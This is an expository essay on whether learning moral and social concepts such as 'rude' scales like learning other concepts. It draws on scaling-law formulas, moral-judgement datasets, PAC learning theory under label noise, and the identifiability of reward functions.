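# Does Learning Moral and Social Concepts Scale Like Learning Other Concepts?

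## What it would mean for moral concepts to scale differently

Machine-learning systems learn to sort things from examples that people have labelled. A labeller might look at a photograph and answer "is this a dog?", or read a short description of something a person did and answer "is this rude?" An engineer can train similar neural networks in the same way on each set of answers, then count their mistakes on new examples. For tasks like recognising dogs, mistakes usually become rarer along a smooth, fairly predictable curve as the training set, the network or the computing power grows. Do mistakes about rudeness follow the same sort of curve, or do moral and social concepts need a different kind of learning that more examples and bigger networks would not supply?

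### Normative concepts

People use normative concepts, such as "rude", "unfair", "cruel" and "obligatory", to say what is right, wrong, appropriate or required. "Dog" is not a normative concept. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) distinguish knowing what is from knowing what should be, and credit the distinction to David Hume. They add that nobody could tell in advance whether training on text would give a model much knowledge of what should be.

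The category of moral and social concepts is wider than morality. Running a blender at dawn is rude but hardly immoral, and the word "should" also appears in advice about health or exams. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that "should I do my homework?" can have different answers depending on whether it is about what the pupil wants, the pupil's goals or the rules. They count only the question about rules as possibly ethical. A dataset that mixes these readings uses one label for several concepts.

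Getting better at "rude" could also mean several different things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A system might get better at predicting what label people will give. It might get better at finding the correct judgement, if there is one, which could differ from what people think, since whole societies once approved of slavery. It might reason better, for instance by noticing which detail of a case changes the verdict. Or it might behave less rudely.

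Almost all the large datasets measure how well a model predicts people's moral judgements, and their makers mostly admit this. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a moral-judgement model called Delphi. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, they describe their aim as a descriptive model of common moral sense, an idea they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's verdicts on cases and looking for the shared pattern. They suggest that refining and filtering common opinion may converge on objective moral truths, if those exist, and that otherwise the method still shows what people share. Talat and colleagues reply that a model that fits such data well will only mimic the population that supplied it, and that people work out ethics through argument and dissent, which an average cannot replace. They are right about the mimicry, because the refining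 and filtering would still have to happen somewhere, and a falling prediction error doesn't show that it has.

The ability to recognise an acceptable action can also differ from the ability to produce one. In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) gave the language model RoBERTa a norm, a situation and a person's goal, and it classified actions as moral or immoral with 93% accuracy. They gave the same information to BART, a text-generating model of the same period, and asked it to write the action. Human raters scored its actions at only 0.66 out of 1 for following (or breaking) the norm as instructed. The size of the gap means little because the models and measures differ, but a scaling curve for classification could not have replaced one for writing.

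### The scaling curve

The standard way to describe how error falls is this:

error(n) = E + A·n^(−α)

Here n is the quantity being scaled up, such as the number of training examples, and error(n) is the share of new cases the system gets wrong. E is the error floor, which remains however large n becomes and equals one minus the best attainable accuracy. The remaining term, A·n^(−α), is the reducible error. A sets its initial size, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast it falls as n grows.

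Suppose that for some concept E = 0.02, A = 0.8 and α = 0.3. With 1,000 examples, n^(−α) is about 0.126. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 0.10, and adding the floor of 0.02 gives an error of about 12%. Each tenfold increase in data roughly halves the reducible part and leaves the floor unchanged. The table compares this concept with one that has a higher floor and one that has a smaller exponent, all with A = 0.8.

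| Training examples | E = 0.02, α = 0.3 | E = 0.15, α = 0.3 | E = 0.02, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 25.1% | 42.1% |
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 20.0% | 33.8% |
| 100,000 | 4.5% | 17.5% | 27.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3% | 16.3% | 22.1% |

Real systems follow the formula only over part of their range. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on translation, text prediction, image classification and speech recognition, using increasingly large subsets of each dataset. With fewer than about 25 images per class, their image classifiers did roughly as well as guessing. With more images, performance followed the power law. The researchers expected each curve to flatten at a floor eventually, partly because of mislabelled examples, but they had reached one only in toy problems. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) attributes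 the floor to randomness in the data itself.

Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that classical theory gives exponents of 1/2 or 1 for simple models, and presents a toy model that can produce any positive exponent. Hestness and colleagues measured much smaller exponents of about 0.31 for naming the object in a photograph, 0.30 for speech, 0.13 for translation and 0.07 for predicting the next word. Halving the reducible error takes about nine times as much data at 0.31 and roughly twenty thousand times as much at 0.07. A moral concept with an exponent of 0.1 would therefore scale more slowly than naming objects in photographs and faster than predicting words, and neither comparison alone would show that it scales unusually.

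Better network designs lowered the error in these experiments without changing the exponent, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the problem than on the network. This is why it makes sense to ask what the exponent is for learning "rude". But the exponent also depends on how errors are counted. When Hestness and colleagues counted an image as correct if the right answer was among the network's top five guesses, the exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.49 on the same photographs.

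### Data, model size and compute

If n is the number of examples, α measures how much adding examples helps. If n is model size, usually the number of adjustable parameters in the network, α measures how much adding capacity helps, and the floor includes any error caused by limited data. Compute, the total arithmetic done in training, grows with both model size and the number of examples, so a compute curve also depends on how the developer divides compute between a bigger network and more data.

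*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports that error follows an approximate power law in the amount of data when model size is fixed, and in model size when the amount of data is fixed. A simple formula with that behaviour is error = E + A·n^(−α) + B·m^(−β), where m is model size. If m never changes, the last term is a constant, and nobody can distinguish it from the floor E on a graph of error against n. In speech recognition experiments by Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. A researcher who had tried only the smaller network would have attributed its limit to speech itself. Similarly, someone who trains one small model on moral judgements and sees it level off can't tell whether the limit comes from the model or from the moral concepts.

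Exponents for different kinds of n should not be compared directly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 configurations of language models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. The distance between a model's preferences and the human average shrank as model size to the power −0.10, or about 21% for every tenfold increase in size. Comparing this 0.10 with the 0.31 for photographs would not show that morality scales slowly, because the 0.31 relates error rate to the amount of data, not distance to model size.

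It is hard to count how many examples a language model has learned a moral concept from. Modern models are pretrained on a vast general body of text, which is full of people praising and blaming each other, and only then fine-tuned on a smaller set for a particular purpose. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) found that the pretrained model Llama-3.1-70B judged about 75% of a sample of everyday moral claims correctly with no fine-tuning on moral labels. A curve that starts counting at the first labelled example therefore measures how well labels draw out or correct what the model has already learned, which may be a much easier task than learning the concept.

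### How the evidence could come out

The least surprising possibility is that moral concepts follow the same scaling formula as other concepts, with parameter values in the usual range. Then "rude" would be a concept like any other, somewhere between photographs and word prediction in difficulty, and any remaining problem could be solved with more data and compute.

Moral concepts might instead follow the formula with a smaller exponent. Here too, the only difference would be the amount of data needed, which might be more than anyone could collect. At α = 0.1, halving the reducible error takes about a thousand times as much data.

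A higher floor is a more awkward case because the formula still holds, with only one number changed, but more of the same examples will not lower the floor. Suppose seven people in ten call an act rude and three do not. A model that must predict the answer of one person picked at random will be wrong at least 30% of the time on that act, whatever it has learned. The floor drops if the model instead has to predict the majority's answer or the share of people giving each answer, or if it receives information about who is answering.

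Researchers can easily mistake a high floor for a small exponent. The middle column of error rates in the table has a true exponent of 0.3, but fitting a pure power law with no floor to its first and last rows gives an exponent of about 0.06. A researcher using that fit would report that the concept is very slow to learn, when the model learns it at the ordinary speed and disagreement keeps the error from falling below the floor.

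The formula itself might fail. Error might stay flat over a wide range of sizes and then drop suddenly. More scale would then eventually be enough, but researchers could not predict from small experiments when the drop would come. A flat stretch at the start proves little, since the image classifiers had one too. Error might also fall and then rise again, for example if larger models became better at reproducing a prejudice common in their training text. More scale would then increase the error, and reducing it would require different data or a different training goal.

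Finally, there might be no single target to converge on. Two towns might disagree about whether leaving food on the plate is rude. A model trained on their pooled answers will learn a blend that depends on how many labellers came from each town. Its error, measured against the same pool, can still fall along a perfect power law, but increasing n won't determine which town's standard the model should learn, or whether it should keep the two apart.

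### Why "dog" is a poor comparison

Nearly everyone agrees about which photographs show dogs, and a labeller in doubt can look again or ask the owner. People often disagree about what is rude, and they have no comparable way to check. If the scaling curve for "rude" were worse than the curve for "dog", the cause might be that rudeness is normative, but it might equally be that people disagree about it or that nobody can check the labels.

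A fair test therefore needs a non-normative task that roughly matches the normative one in how much people disagree and how hard the answers are to check. "Does this person look tired?" and "Is this remark sarcastic?" are plausible candidates. Checking matters because it affects the supply of good training material. A program can mark millions of sums at almost no cost, which gives developers a cleaner signal than any crowd of labellers can provide for rudeness. The two tasks should also share a scoring rule, since the top-five rule changed the exponent for photographs, and have similar amounts of relevant text in pretraining, which is harder to arrange.

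The nearest thing to such a comparison is an experiment on labels in *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,000 items in each of four settings (clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments) and invented a simple code of rules for each setting. One group of labellers saw only factual questions, such as whether the dog in the picture was large, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a labeller ticked any forbidden feature. Another group saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Twenty labellers in each group labelled each item.

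Labellers who judged whether the rule was broken found fewer violations than those who judged only the facts, although the two procedures should logically agree. For meals and dogs, the average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points. Giving the factual group some context, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces, did not close the gap. Ordinary disagreement does not explain it either, since vagueness about what counts as "large" should affect both groups alike. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, may harm someone.

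The difference between factual labels and direct judgements also affected the models. Training on the factual labels and testing on direct judgements reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. This suggests an error floor that adding more factual labels would not remove, because the model would be learning to predict a different judgement from the one it is tested on. The experiment does not plot a scaling curve for each kind of judgement, so it leaves open whether models learn normative labels more slowly once a developer has collected the right ones.

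### Four datasets

Much of the evidence on moral learning comes from four English text datasets, whose creators produced the "right answers" in quite different ways.

ETHICS, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. In one item, someone asks, "Could you walk my dog now?", and the model must decide whether it is reasonable to refuse because the dog had a walk half an hour ago, or because the neighbours do not walk theirs. Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The longer stories come from a Reddit forum whose users vote on who was in the wrong, and the main set includes only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This filtering makes the labels cleaner but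 the error floor artificially low, so a scaling curve on ETHICS describes performance on moral questions that people in these countries hardly argue about.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Workers wrote them in response to 104,000 everyday situations taken from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Of the 137 workers, 89% were white, and almost all had lived in the United States for ten years or more. When labelling how good or bad an action was, they had to record the verdict already in the rule, not their own. To capture disagreement, they separately estimated what share of people would accept the rule. A model can therefore score well on the verdict label partly by reading comprehension, since the blender rule, for example, already contains the word "rude".

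Moral Stories, by Emelin and colleagues, contains 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each gives a norm, a situation and a goal, then one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, with a consequence for each. In one story, the norm is that rescuing an animal is good, and Jan wants a dog. Jan adopts one from the county shelter in the moral version and buys one from a puppy mill in the immoral version. The labels come from the workers, who wrote one action to be moral and the other to be immoral, and a later validation round removed inadequate stories. Workers tended to give moral actions pleasant consequences. Classifiers given only an action and its consequence told moral from immoral actions 98 to 99% of the time, apparently by relying on how pleasant the consequence sounded.

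The Commonsense Norm Bank, which Jiang and colleagues assembled to train Delphi, is the largest of these datasets, with 1.7 million items. It combines Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS with a collection on social bias and another that compares pairs of actions. It keeps the original crowdworkers' judgements. One item is the statement that it is wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend, and the expected answer is "No, it's ok".

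That item is a machine-made negation of a rule from Social Chemistry 101, and the Norm Bank holds many such variants. Each of the 12,000 Moral Stories appears twelve times, because each of its two actions is phrased as both a statement and a question, with three levels of background detail. Plotting a curve against Norm Bank items would therefore count 144,000 examples from these stories, although workers wrote only 24,000 actions. The number of actions is the better sample size for measuring how much a model learns from each new judgement.

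## How many examples a noisy concept needs in learning theory

Knowing how many judgements a dataset contains is of limited use without knowing how many are enough. Learning theory, a field between computer science and statistics, has answers for idealised learners. A learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. This number depends on whether the labels are noisy and on whether any rule the learner can choose fits them.

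### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the example of a child looking at a picture book while an adult says whether each picture shows a dog. The child must then classify new pictures. The framework also fits a newcomer to a town who watches how people behave while a resident says which acts are rude.

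The learner chooses a rule from a hypothesis class, the set of rules it can consider. The training cases and the later test cases come at random from the same fixed source. The learner aims for an error of at most ε on new cases, and its chance of missing that target must be at most δ. It cannot aim for zero error, because some rare situation may never come up in training. It also cannot be certain of reaching ε, because the training cases may happen to be unrepresentative.

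Suppose that one rule in the class matches every label. The learner can then pick any rule that agrees with all its examples. A rule with an error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule agrees with all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives a sufficient number of examples:

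m = (ln |H| + ln 1/δ) / ε

Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each act, and an act is rude when it meets some fixed set of conditions, such as being loud, early and not an emergency. In a simple method that Servedio describes, the learner starts with a list of every possible condition and removes any that a rude act fails to meet. Each feature can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 500 examples are enough, because the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible rules.

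Many classes contain infinitely many rules. For example, "rude if louder than x decibels" is a different rule for every x. For such classes, the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), written d, replaces ln |H|. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Loudness thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label any single noise either way, but cannot label a quiet noise rude and a louder one acceptable. If a handshake is acceptable when its length falls between two limits, the VC dimension is 2, because no pair of limits accepts the shortest and longest of three handshakes while rejecting the middle one.

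The best possible sample complexity, up to a constant factor, is

n ≈ (d + ln 1/δ) / ε

After decades of work by theorists, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed the last unnecessary logarithmic factor from this result.

### When no available rule is right

Now suppose the newcomer considers only how loud an act is and what time it happens, while the residents also care about who is present. No rule in the newcomer's class matches all the labels. The best the newcomer can do is come close to the best rule in the class, so ε now means the error in excess of that rule's. In this setting, which theorists call agnostic learning, the requirement becomes

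n ≈ (d + ln 1/δ) / ε²

If d = 100 and δ = 0.05, and we ignore constants, tightening ε from 10% to 1% raises the requirement from about 1,000 examples to about 10,000 when the class contains a perfect rule. When the class has no perfect rule, the requirement rises from about 10,000 to about a million. The lack of a perfect rule multiplies the requirement by 1/ε, a factor that grows as the target gets stricter. In the scaling formula without a perfect rule, the best rule's error becomes part of the floor E, and the exponent α falls from 1 to 1/2.

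The rate changes because two imperfect rules can disagree on many cases and still have almost the same error. Suppose they disagree on 40% of cases, made up of 22.5% where rule A is right and 17.5% where rule B is right. In 400 examples, they would disagree on about 160. Rule A should be right on about 90 of these and rule B on 70, but chance typically moves each count by about six. Halving the gap in error from 5 percentage points to 2.5 would quadruple the number of examples needed to separate the rules equally well, to 1,600. When the class contains a perfect rule, a single mistake eliminates a rival, so halving the rival's error only doubles the number of examples needed.

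A learning curve can show both rates. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, study how the guarantee depends on τ, the error of the best rule in the class. Ignoring δ and logarithmic factors, the excess error is about √(τd/n) + d/n. The d/n term is larger until n reaches d/τ, after which the square-root term is larger. With d = 100 and τ = 0.01, the guarantee improves at the fast rate up to roughly 10,000 examples and at the slow rate after that. Someone who measured only the first stretch would overestimate how much more data would help.

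A learner can need many examples even when people agree on every label. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that have no randomness but come from a rule outside the class. For some classes, the number of examples needed still grows as d/ε². For classes in which any two rules differ on only a limited number of possible cases, it grows roughly as 1/ε, because the learner can memorise the labels it has seen. A slow rate on "rude" could therefore arise because the learner's rules are too simple.

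### Labels flipped at random

Real labels also contain mistakes. If a learner strikes out every rule that contradicts an example, one wrong label can eliminate the correct rule. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, prove this for a method that learns what a person wants from a robot by asking which of two movements the person prefers. One false answer permanently removes the person's real preferences from the candidates, unless the method allows for errors. A learner with noisy labels has to choose the rule that contradicts the fewest of them.

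Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed the simplest kind of label noise in 1988. Each correct label flips with the same probability η, which is below one half, whatever the case is about. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the central identity:

disagreement with noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

A rule disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives the identity. The best rule still has the fewest disagreements on average, but noise multiplies the average gap between any two rules by 1 − 2η. Since the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows as one over its square, noise multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2η)².

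| Flip rate η | Disagreement of a perfect rule with the labels | Disagreement of a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases | Examples needed relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 26% | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 34% | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | 25 |
| 0.45 | 45% | 46% | 100 |

Learning from noisy labels takes modestly more examples up to a flip rate of about 0.2, after which the number needed rises steeply. At a flip rate of one half, the labels are random and no amount of data helps.

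Angluin and Laird's bound contains 1/ε², but Diochnos reports that Laird later improved it to 1/ε. Random flips therefore multiply the number of examples needed without changing how it grows as ε shrinks, provided the class contains a perfect rule. Unlike in the agnostic case, a rule with a true error of ε differs from the perfect rule on only a share ε of cases. On the rest, the two rules give the same answer, so noise in those labels doesn't affect the comparison. The learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² cases on which the rules differ, and it has to see 1/ε times as many cases to find them. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a matching lower bound, so no method can avoid the noise factor, even if it receives its examples as quantum states.

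Random label flips would shift a learning curve sideways on logarithmic axes without changing its slope. If the same factor applied to a network with an exponent of 0.3, a flip rate of 0.3 would make its reducible error about 1.7 times as large at every training size. If a researcher found a smaller exponent for "rude" than for "dog", random labelling errors could not explain the difference.

The identity also helps estimate the flip rate, η. If the class contains a perfect rule, the lowest disagreement rate that any rule achieves approaches η as the data grows, and Diochnos describes an algorithm that uses this to find a safe upper limit for η. The estimate fails if the class has no perfect rule. A remaining disagreement of 26% could mean a flip rate of 0.26 and a perfect rule, or a flip rate of 0.2 and a best rule that is wrong on 10% of cases, so the disagreement rate alone can't distinguish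 careless labellers from an inadequate model.

### Flips that gather around close cases

Labellers make more mistakes on some cases than others. Almost nobody mislabels spitting at a waiter, but people may well disagree about leaving a party without saying goodbye. Theorists model this by letting the flip rate vary by case and treating the majority answer as correct. Whether the majority is the right target is a separate question. The margin of a case is the difference between the shares of people giving the two answers, so it is 0.6 for an 80 to 20 split and 0.1 for a 55 to 45 split.

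Under Massart noise, every case has a margin of at least some fixed h above zero. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) shows that the excess error is then at most about d/(nh), apart from a logarithmic factor, once n exceeds d/h². With fewer examples, the guarantee is only the slow rate, √(d/n). If d = 100 and the closest cases split 55 to 45, so that h = 0.1, the fast rate begins at around 10,000 examples. This is the reverse of the curve for a class with no perfect rule, which starts fast and becomes slow. When every case has the same flip rate η, h equals 1 − 2η. The paper measures error against the noisy labels, and dividing by h again converts this to the share of cases the learner gets wrong, which gives the same factor as in the table.

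The Tsybakov condition allows margins arbitrarily close to zero but limits how many cases have them. *Risk Bounds for Embedded Variable Selection in Classification Trees* (2011) uses a form in which the share of cases with a margin of at most t is no more than C·t^(1/(κ−1)), where C is a constant and κ is greater than 1. If κ = 2 and C = 1, at most 10% of cases have a margin below 0.1 and at most 1% have a margin below 0.01. A larger κ allows more cases with small margins.

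Massart and Nédélec report that exponents under this condition lie between 1/2 and 1. With κ = 2 and a sufficiently simple class, the exponent is close to 2/3, so halving the excess error takes about 2.8 times as much data, compared with twice as much at the fast rate and four times as much at the slow one.

When people are almost evenly split over a case, the majority view is hard to learn, but getting it wrong adds little error. If residents split 51 to 49 over an act, it takes on the order of 2,500 labels for that act alone to find the majority view. A model that picks the minority view, however, makes only two more wrong predictions per hundred than one that picks the majority view. The slow rate of √(d/n) comes from the worst distributions, which have cases arbitrarily close to an even split, and Massart and Nédélec call that general bound "over-pessimistic".

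"Rude" may have many more close cases than "dog", which is one precise reason it could have a smaller exponent. But "tired" or "sarcastic" may have just as many as "rude", and the exponent falls only from 1 to 1/2 between the theory's two extremes.

### Spending a labelling budget

Developers who collect noisy labels often ask several people about each item and keep the majority answer. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 0.3. With five labels per item, the majority answer is wrong when at least three labels are, which happens 16% of the time. This nearly halves the error rate but takes five times as many labels. The table uses the factor 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the majority answer's error rate, to show what it takes to match 1,000 perfectly labelled items.

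| Labels per item | Majority answer wrong | Items needed | Labels needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| 3 | 22% | 3,100 | 9,300 |
| 5 | 16% | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| 9 | 10% | 1,550 | 14,000 |

By the same calculation, labelling many items once each requires the fewest labels at every flip rate between zero and one half. Taking a majority discards information, since a vote of three to two counts the same as a vote of five to nothing. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a method that also estimates how reliable each worker is. It proves that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times when the quality of the workers exceeds a threshold.

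The calculation assumes that unlabelled items are free. If a new item costs more than about 1.2 labels, collecting five labels per item becomes cheaper than collecting one. This matters for moral datasets because workers often write the scenarios. If writing a scenario costs as much as ten labels, matching 1,000 clean items costs the equivalent of about 69,000 labels with one label per item and 33,000 with five. Situations taken from an online forum are much closer to free.

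The other assumptions are that each item has a correct answer, that every label has the same chance of being wrong, and that labellers err independently. Five labellers who grew up with the same mistaken idea about an act give the developer little more information than one would. Developers can also combine labels in ways other than majority voting. In tests on small photographs with artificial labelling errors, *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that expectation maximisation, a slower statistical method, often left fewer wrong answers than a majority vote.

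A developer can also save labels by choosing which items to send out. Hanneke and Yang (2014) prove in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that a learner that picks its own items needs fewer labels than one that receives them at random, once the target error is small enough. Their result holds under Tsybakov noise for any class with a finite VC dimension. Xie and colleagues ask people only about pairs of movements on which the remaining candidate rules differ. If all the answers are correct, their bound on the number of questions grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/ε. Reducing the error from 5% to 0.5% then less than doubles the bound's main term, but would multiply the number of random examples by ten.

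### What the bounds imply for moral concepts

None of these formulas depends on what the labels are about, so two concepts with the same VC dimension, the same noise and an equally good rule in the class have the same guarantee, even if one concept is dogs and the other is cruelty. To argue within this theory that moral concepts need more data, one would have to show that they need a richer class of rules, have noisier labels or fit the available rules less well.

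VC dimension is a property of a class of concepts, not of a single concept. In these terms, calling morality complicated means that a class must be rich to contain a good enough rule. Suppose etiquette consisted of unrelated, arbitrary conventions for 10,000 situations. A class that could express every possible set of such conventions would have a VC dimension of 10,000, and reaching an error of 5% would take on the order of 200,000 examples. If a few principles settled most of those situations, a much smaller class would contain a good rule, and a few hundred examples might be enough.

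In economists' models of preference, the number of examples needed depends heavily on the class of preferences considered. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2018) considers an observer who tries to predict what a shopper will buy at new prices. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra had earlier shown that if the observer knows only that the shopper prefers more of each good to less, no finite number of observed purchases guarantees useful predictions. Zadimoghaddam and Roth show that if the shopper's value for a basket is a weighted sum of the goods in it, a number of observations roughly proportional to the square of the number of goods is enough.

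*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) finds a similar contrast for choices between payments spread over T periods. If people may discount later payments by any decreasing set of weights, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. If the weights follow one of the standard formulas for impatience, it grows only with the logarithm of T. In both cases, the structure that a person's wants are assumed to have determines whether they can be learned from few examples, only from many, or not at all.

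A developer can rarely improve one of these quantities without affecting another. If the learner can consider who is present, what was said earlier and what local custom requires, the class is more likely to contain a good rule, but d also increases. A learner may therefore do better with a crude rule when the moral dataset is small and a subtle one when it is large, even though the concept is the same.

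### Where the bounds stop being informative

PAC guarantees have to hold for every possible source of cases, including ones designed to defeat the learner, but a real task has only one source. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, point out that the usual bounds may therefore be too pessimistic, and they work out how fast the excess error can fall when the source stays fixed as data accumulates. The best achievable rate is always exponential, nearly exponential, somewhat faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow. Every class with a finite number of rules has the exponential rate. The 3.5 billion possible rules about loud and early acts are such a class, so even with noisy labels and no perfect rule, the excess error would eventually fall faster than any power law, though how soon depends on the source.

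For large neural networks, the standard bounds are usually uninformative. Ben-David and colleagues note that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. A class that flexible has a VC dimension at least comparable to the number of training examples, so d/n is around 1 or more and the guarantee permits any error rate. Yet such networks often classify new cases well. The sample-complexity formulas also assume that the learner finds the best rule in its class. Diochnos shows that finding the rule that contradicts the fewest training examples can be computationally intractable even for simple lists of required features, and training a network is not guaranteed to find it.

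Pretraining widens the gap between theory and practice, since the Llama model that Alizadeh and colleagues tested judged most moral claims correctly without any moral labels. In PAC terms, we can think of pretraining as leaving the learner with a short list of plausible rules. If the list had 1,000 entries and one of them were right, about 200 clean labels would be enough for an error of 5% with 95% confidence. At a flip rate of 0.3, the factor of 6.25 would raise that to about 1,250. Nobody knows how to read such a list off a real network, so the calculation can't predict how many labels a particular model needs, but it illustrates how pretraining could reduce the number.

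PAC learning also assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Servedio compares a learner tested on cases from a different source to an animal that has learned which plants are safe in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. A model trained on short written scenarios is in a similar position when it judges a long conversation, and training it on more short scenarios doesn't guarantee that it will judge long conversations accurately.

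Measured exponents do not follow from these bounds either. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured are below 1/2, the lowest value that the standard theory gives. In Hanneke and Moran's classification, an exponent of 0.1 that continued indefinitely would mean either that the class was in the arbitrarily slow category or that the training method was worse than the best possible one. A measured curve covers only a finite range, so it cannot establish either. The arbitrarily slow category also includes every small exponent, so it cannot be used to predict whether "rude" should have an exponent of 0.1 or 0.3. Hutter's toy model does produce specific small exponents, but they depend on how often rare items occur, which a researcher would have to measure for rude acts before using the model to predict anything about them.

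## When more data cannot settle what is being learned

Sample complexity formulas give the number of examples a learner needs to predict labels. Developers often want to learn something the labels do not record directly, such as how much people care about an outcome or which of two actions would be better for them overall. A learner may predict the labels as well as possible and still be unable to determine this, because several answers would produce the same labels.

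### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine its value. Suppose a newcomer to a town learns that a resident thinks insulting a guest is worse than ignoring one, and that ignoring one is worse than arriving late. The resident may think insulting a guest is slightly worse than ignoring one, or a hundred times worse. The newcomer cannot find out which by hearing the same ranking again, but could learn more by asking whether the resident would rather ignore a guest for certain or take a 10% risk of insulting one.

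*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what several kinds of data cannot determine about a reward function. A reward function gives a number to everything that can happen at each step of a task. A data source is a function f that turns the true reward function into observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The table simplifies the paper's results.

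| What the learner observes | What stays open with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, with random errors of a known logistic form | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| The same comparisons without errors | At least the unit of the scale, and in some tasks everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Choices between gambles over whole courses of behaviour | The unit of the scale, the rewards for events that never come up, and some shifts of reward between earlier and later steps |
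| All the best actions in every situation | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best |

The remaining ambiguity may not matter when the newcomer is choosing between outcomes that are certain, because a ranking is enough for that. But to choose between a certain snub and a risk of an insult, the newcomer needs to know how much worse the insult is.

Ambiguity that was harmless in one setting can also matter in another. Suppose a learner watches someone who teases people at parties, where teasing amuses nine people in ten and hurts the tenth. From these choices, the learner can infer at most the average value the person gives teasing, say +1. The person might count amusing someone as +2 and hurting someone as −8, or might count both as +1. At a funeral, where teasing would hurt half of those present, the average falls to −3 in the first case but stays at +1 in the second.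 Skalse and colleagues prove that such choices place essentially no limit on the learned values wherever the probabilities of the outcomes have changed.

### Separating values from mistakes

The results in the table assume that the learner knows how a person's values turn into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour, including any mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always output the observed behaviour.

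Suppose someone always apologises after stepping on a stranger's foot. They may care about strangers and choose actions that serve that concern. Someone who wanted strangers to suffer, but always did the opposite of what would achieve it, would apologise just as often. So would someone who cared about nothing and apologised out of habit. All three explanations predict every apology, so observing another thousand would not help us choose between them.

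Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Reversing both the values and the planner only adds two minus signs, so the explanation in which the person wants strangers to suffer is about as simple as the one in which the person cares about them. The explanation from habit is simpler still, since it needs only a description of the behaviour, which every correct explanation has to reproduce anyway. A realistic account would also have to record how strongly each bias affects each decision.

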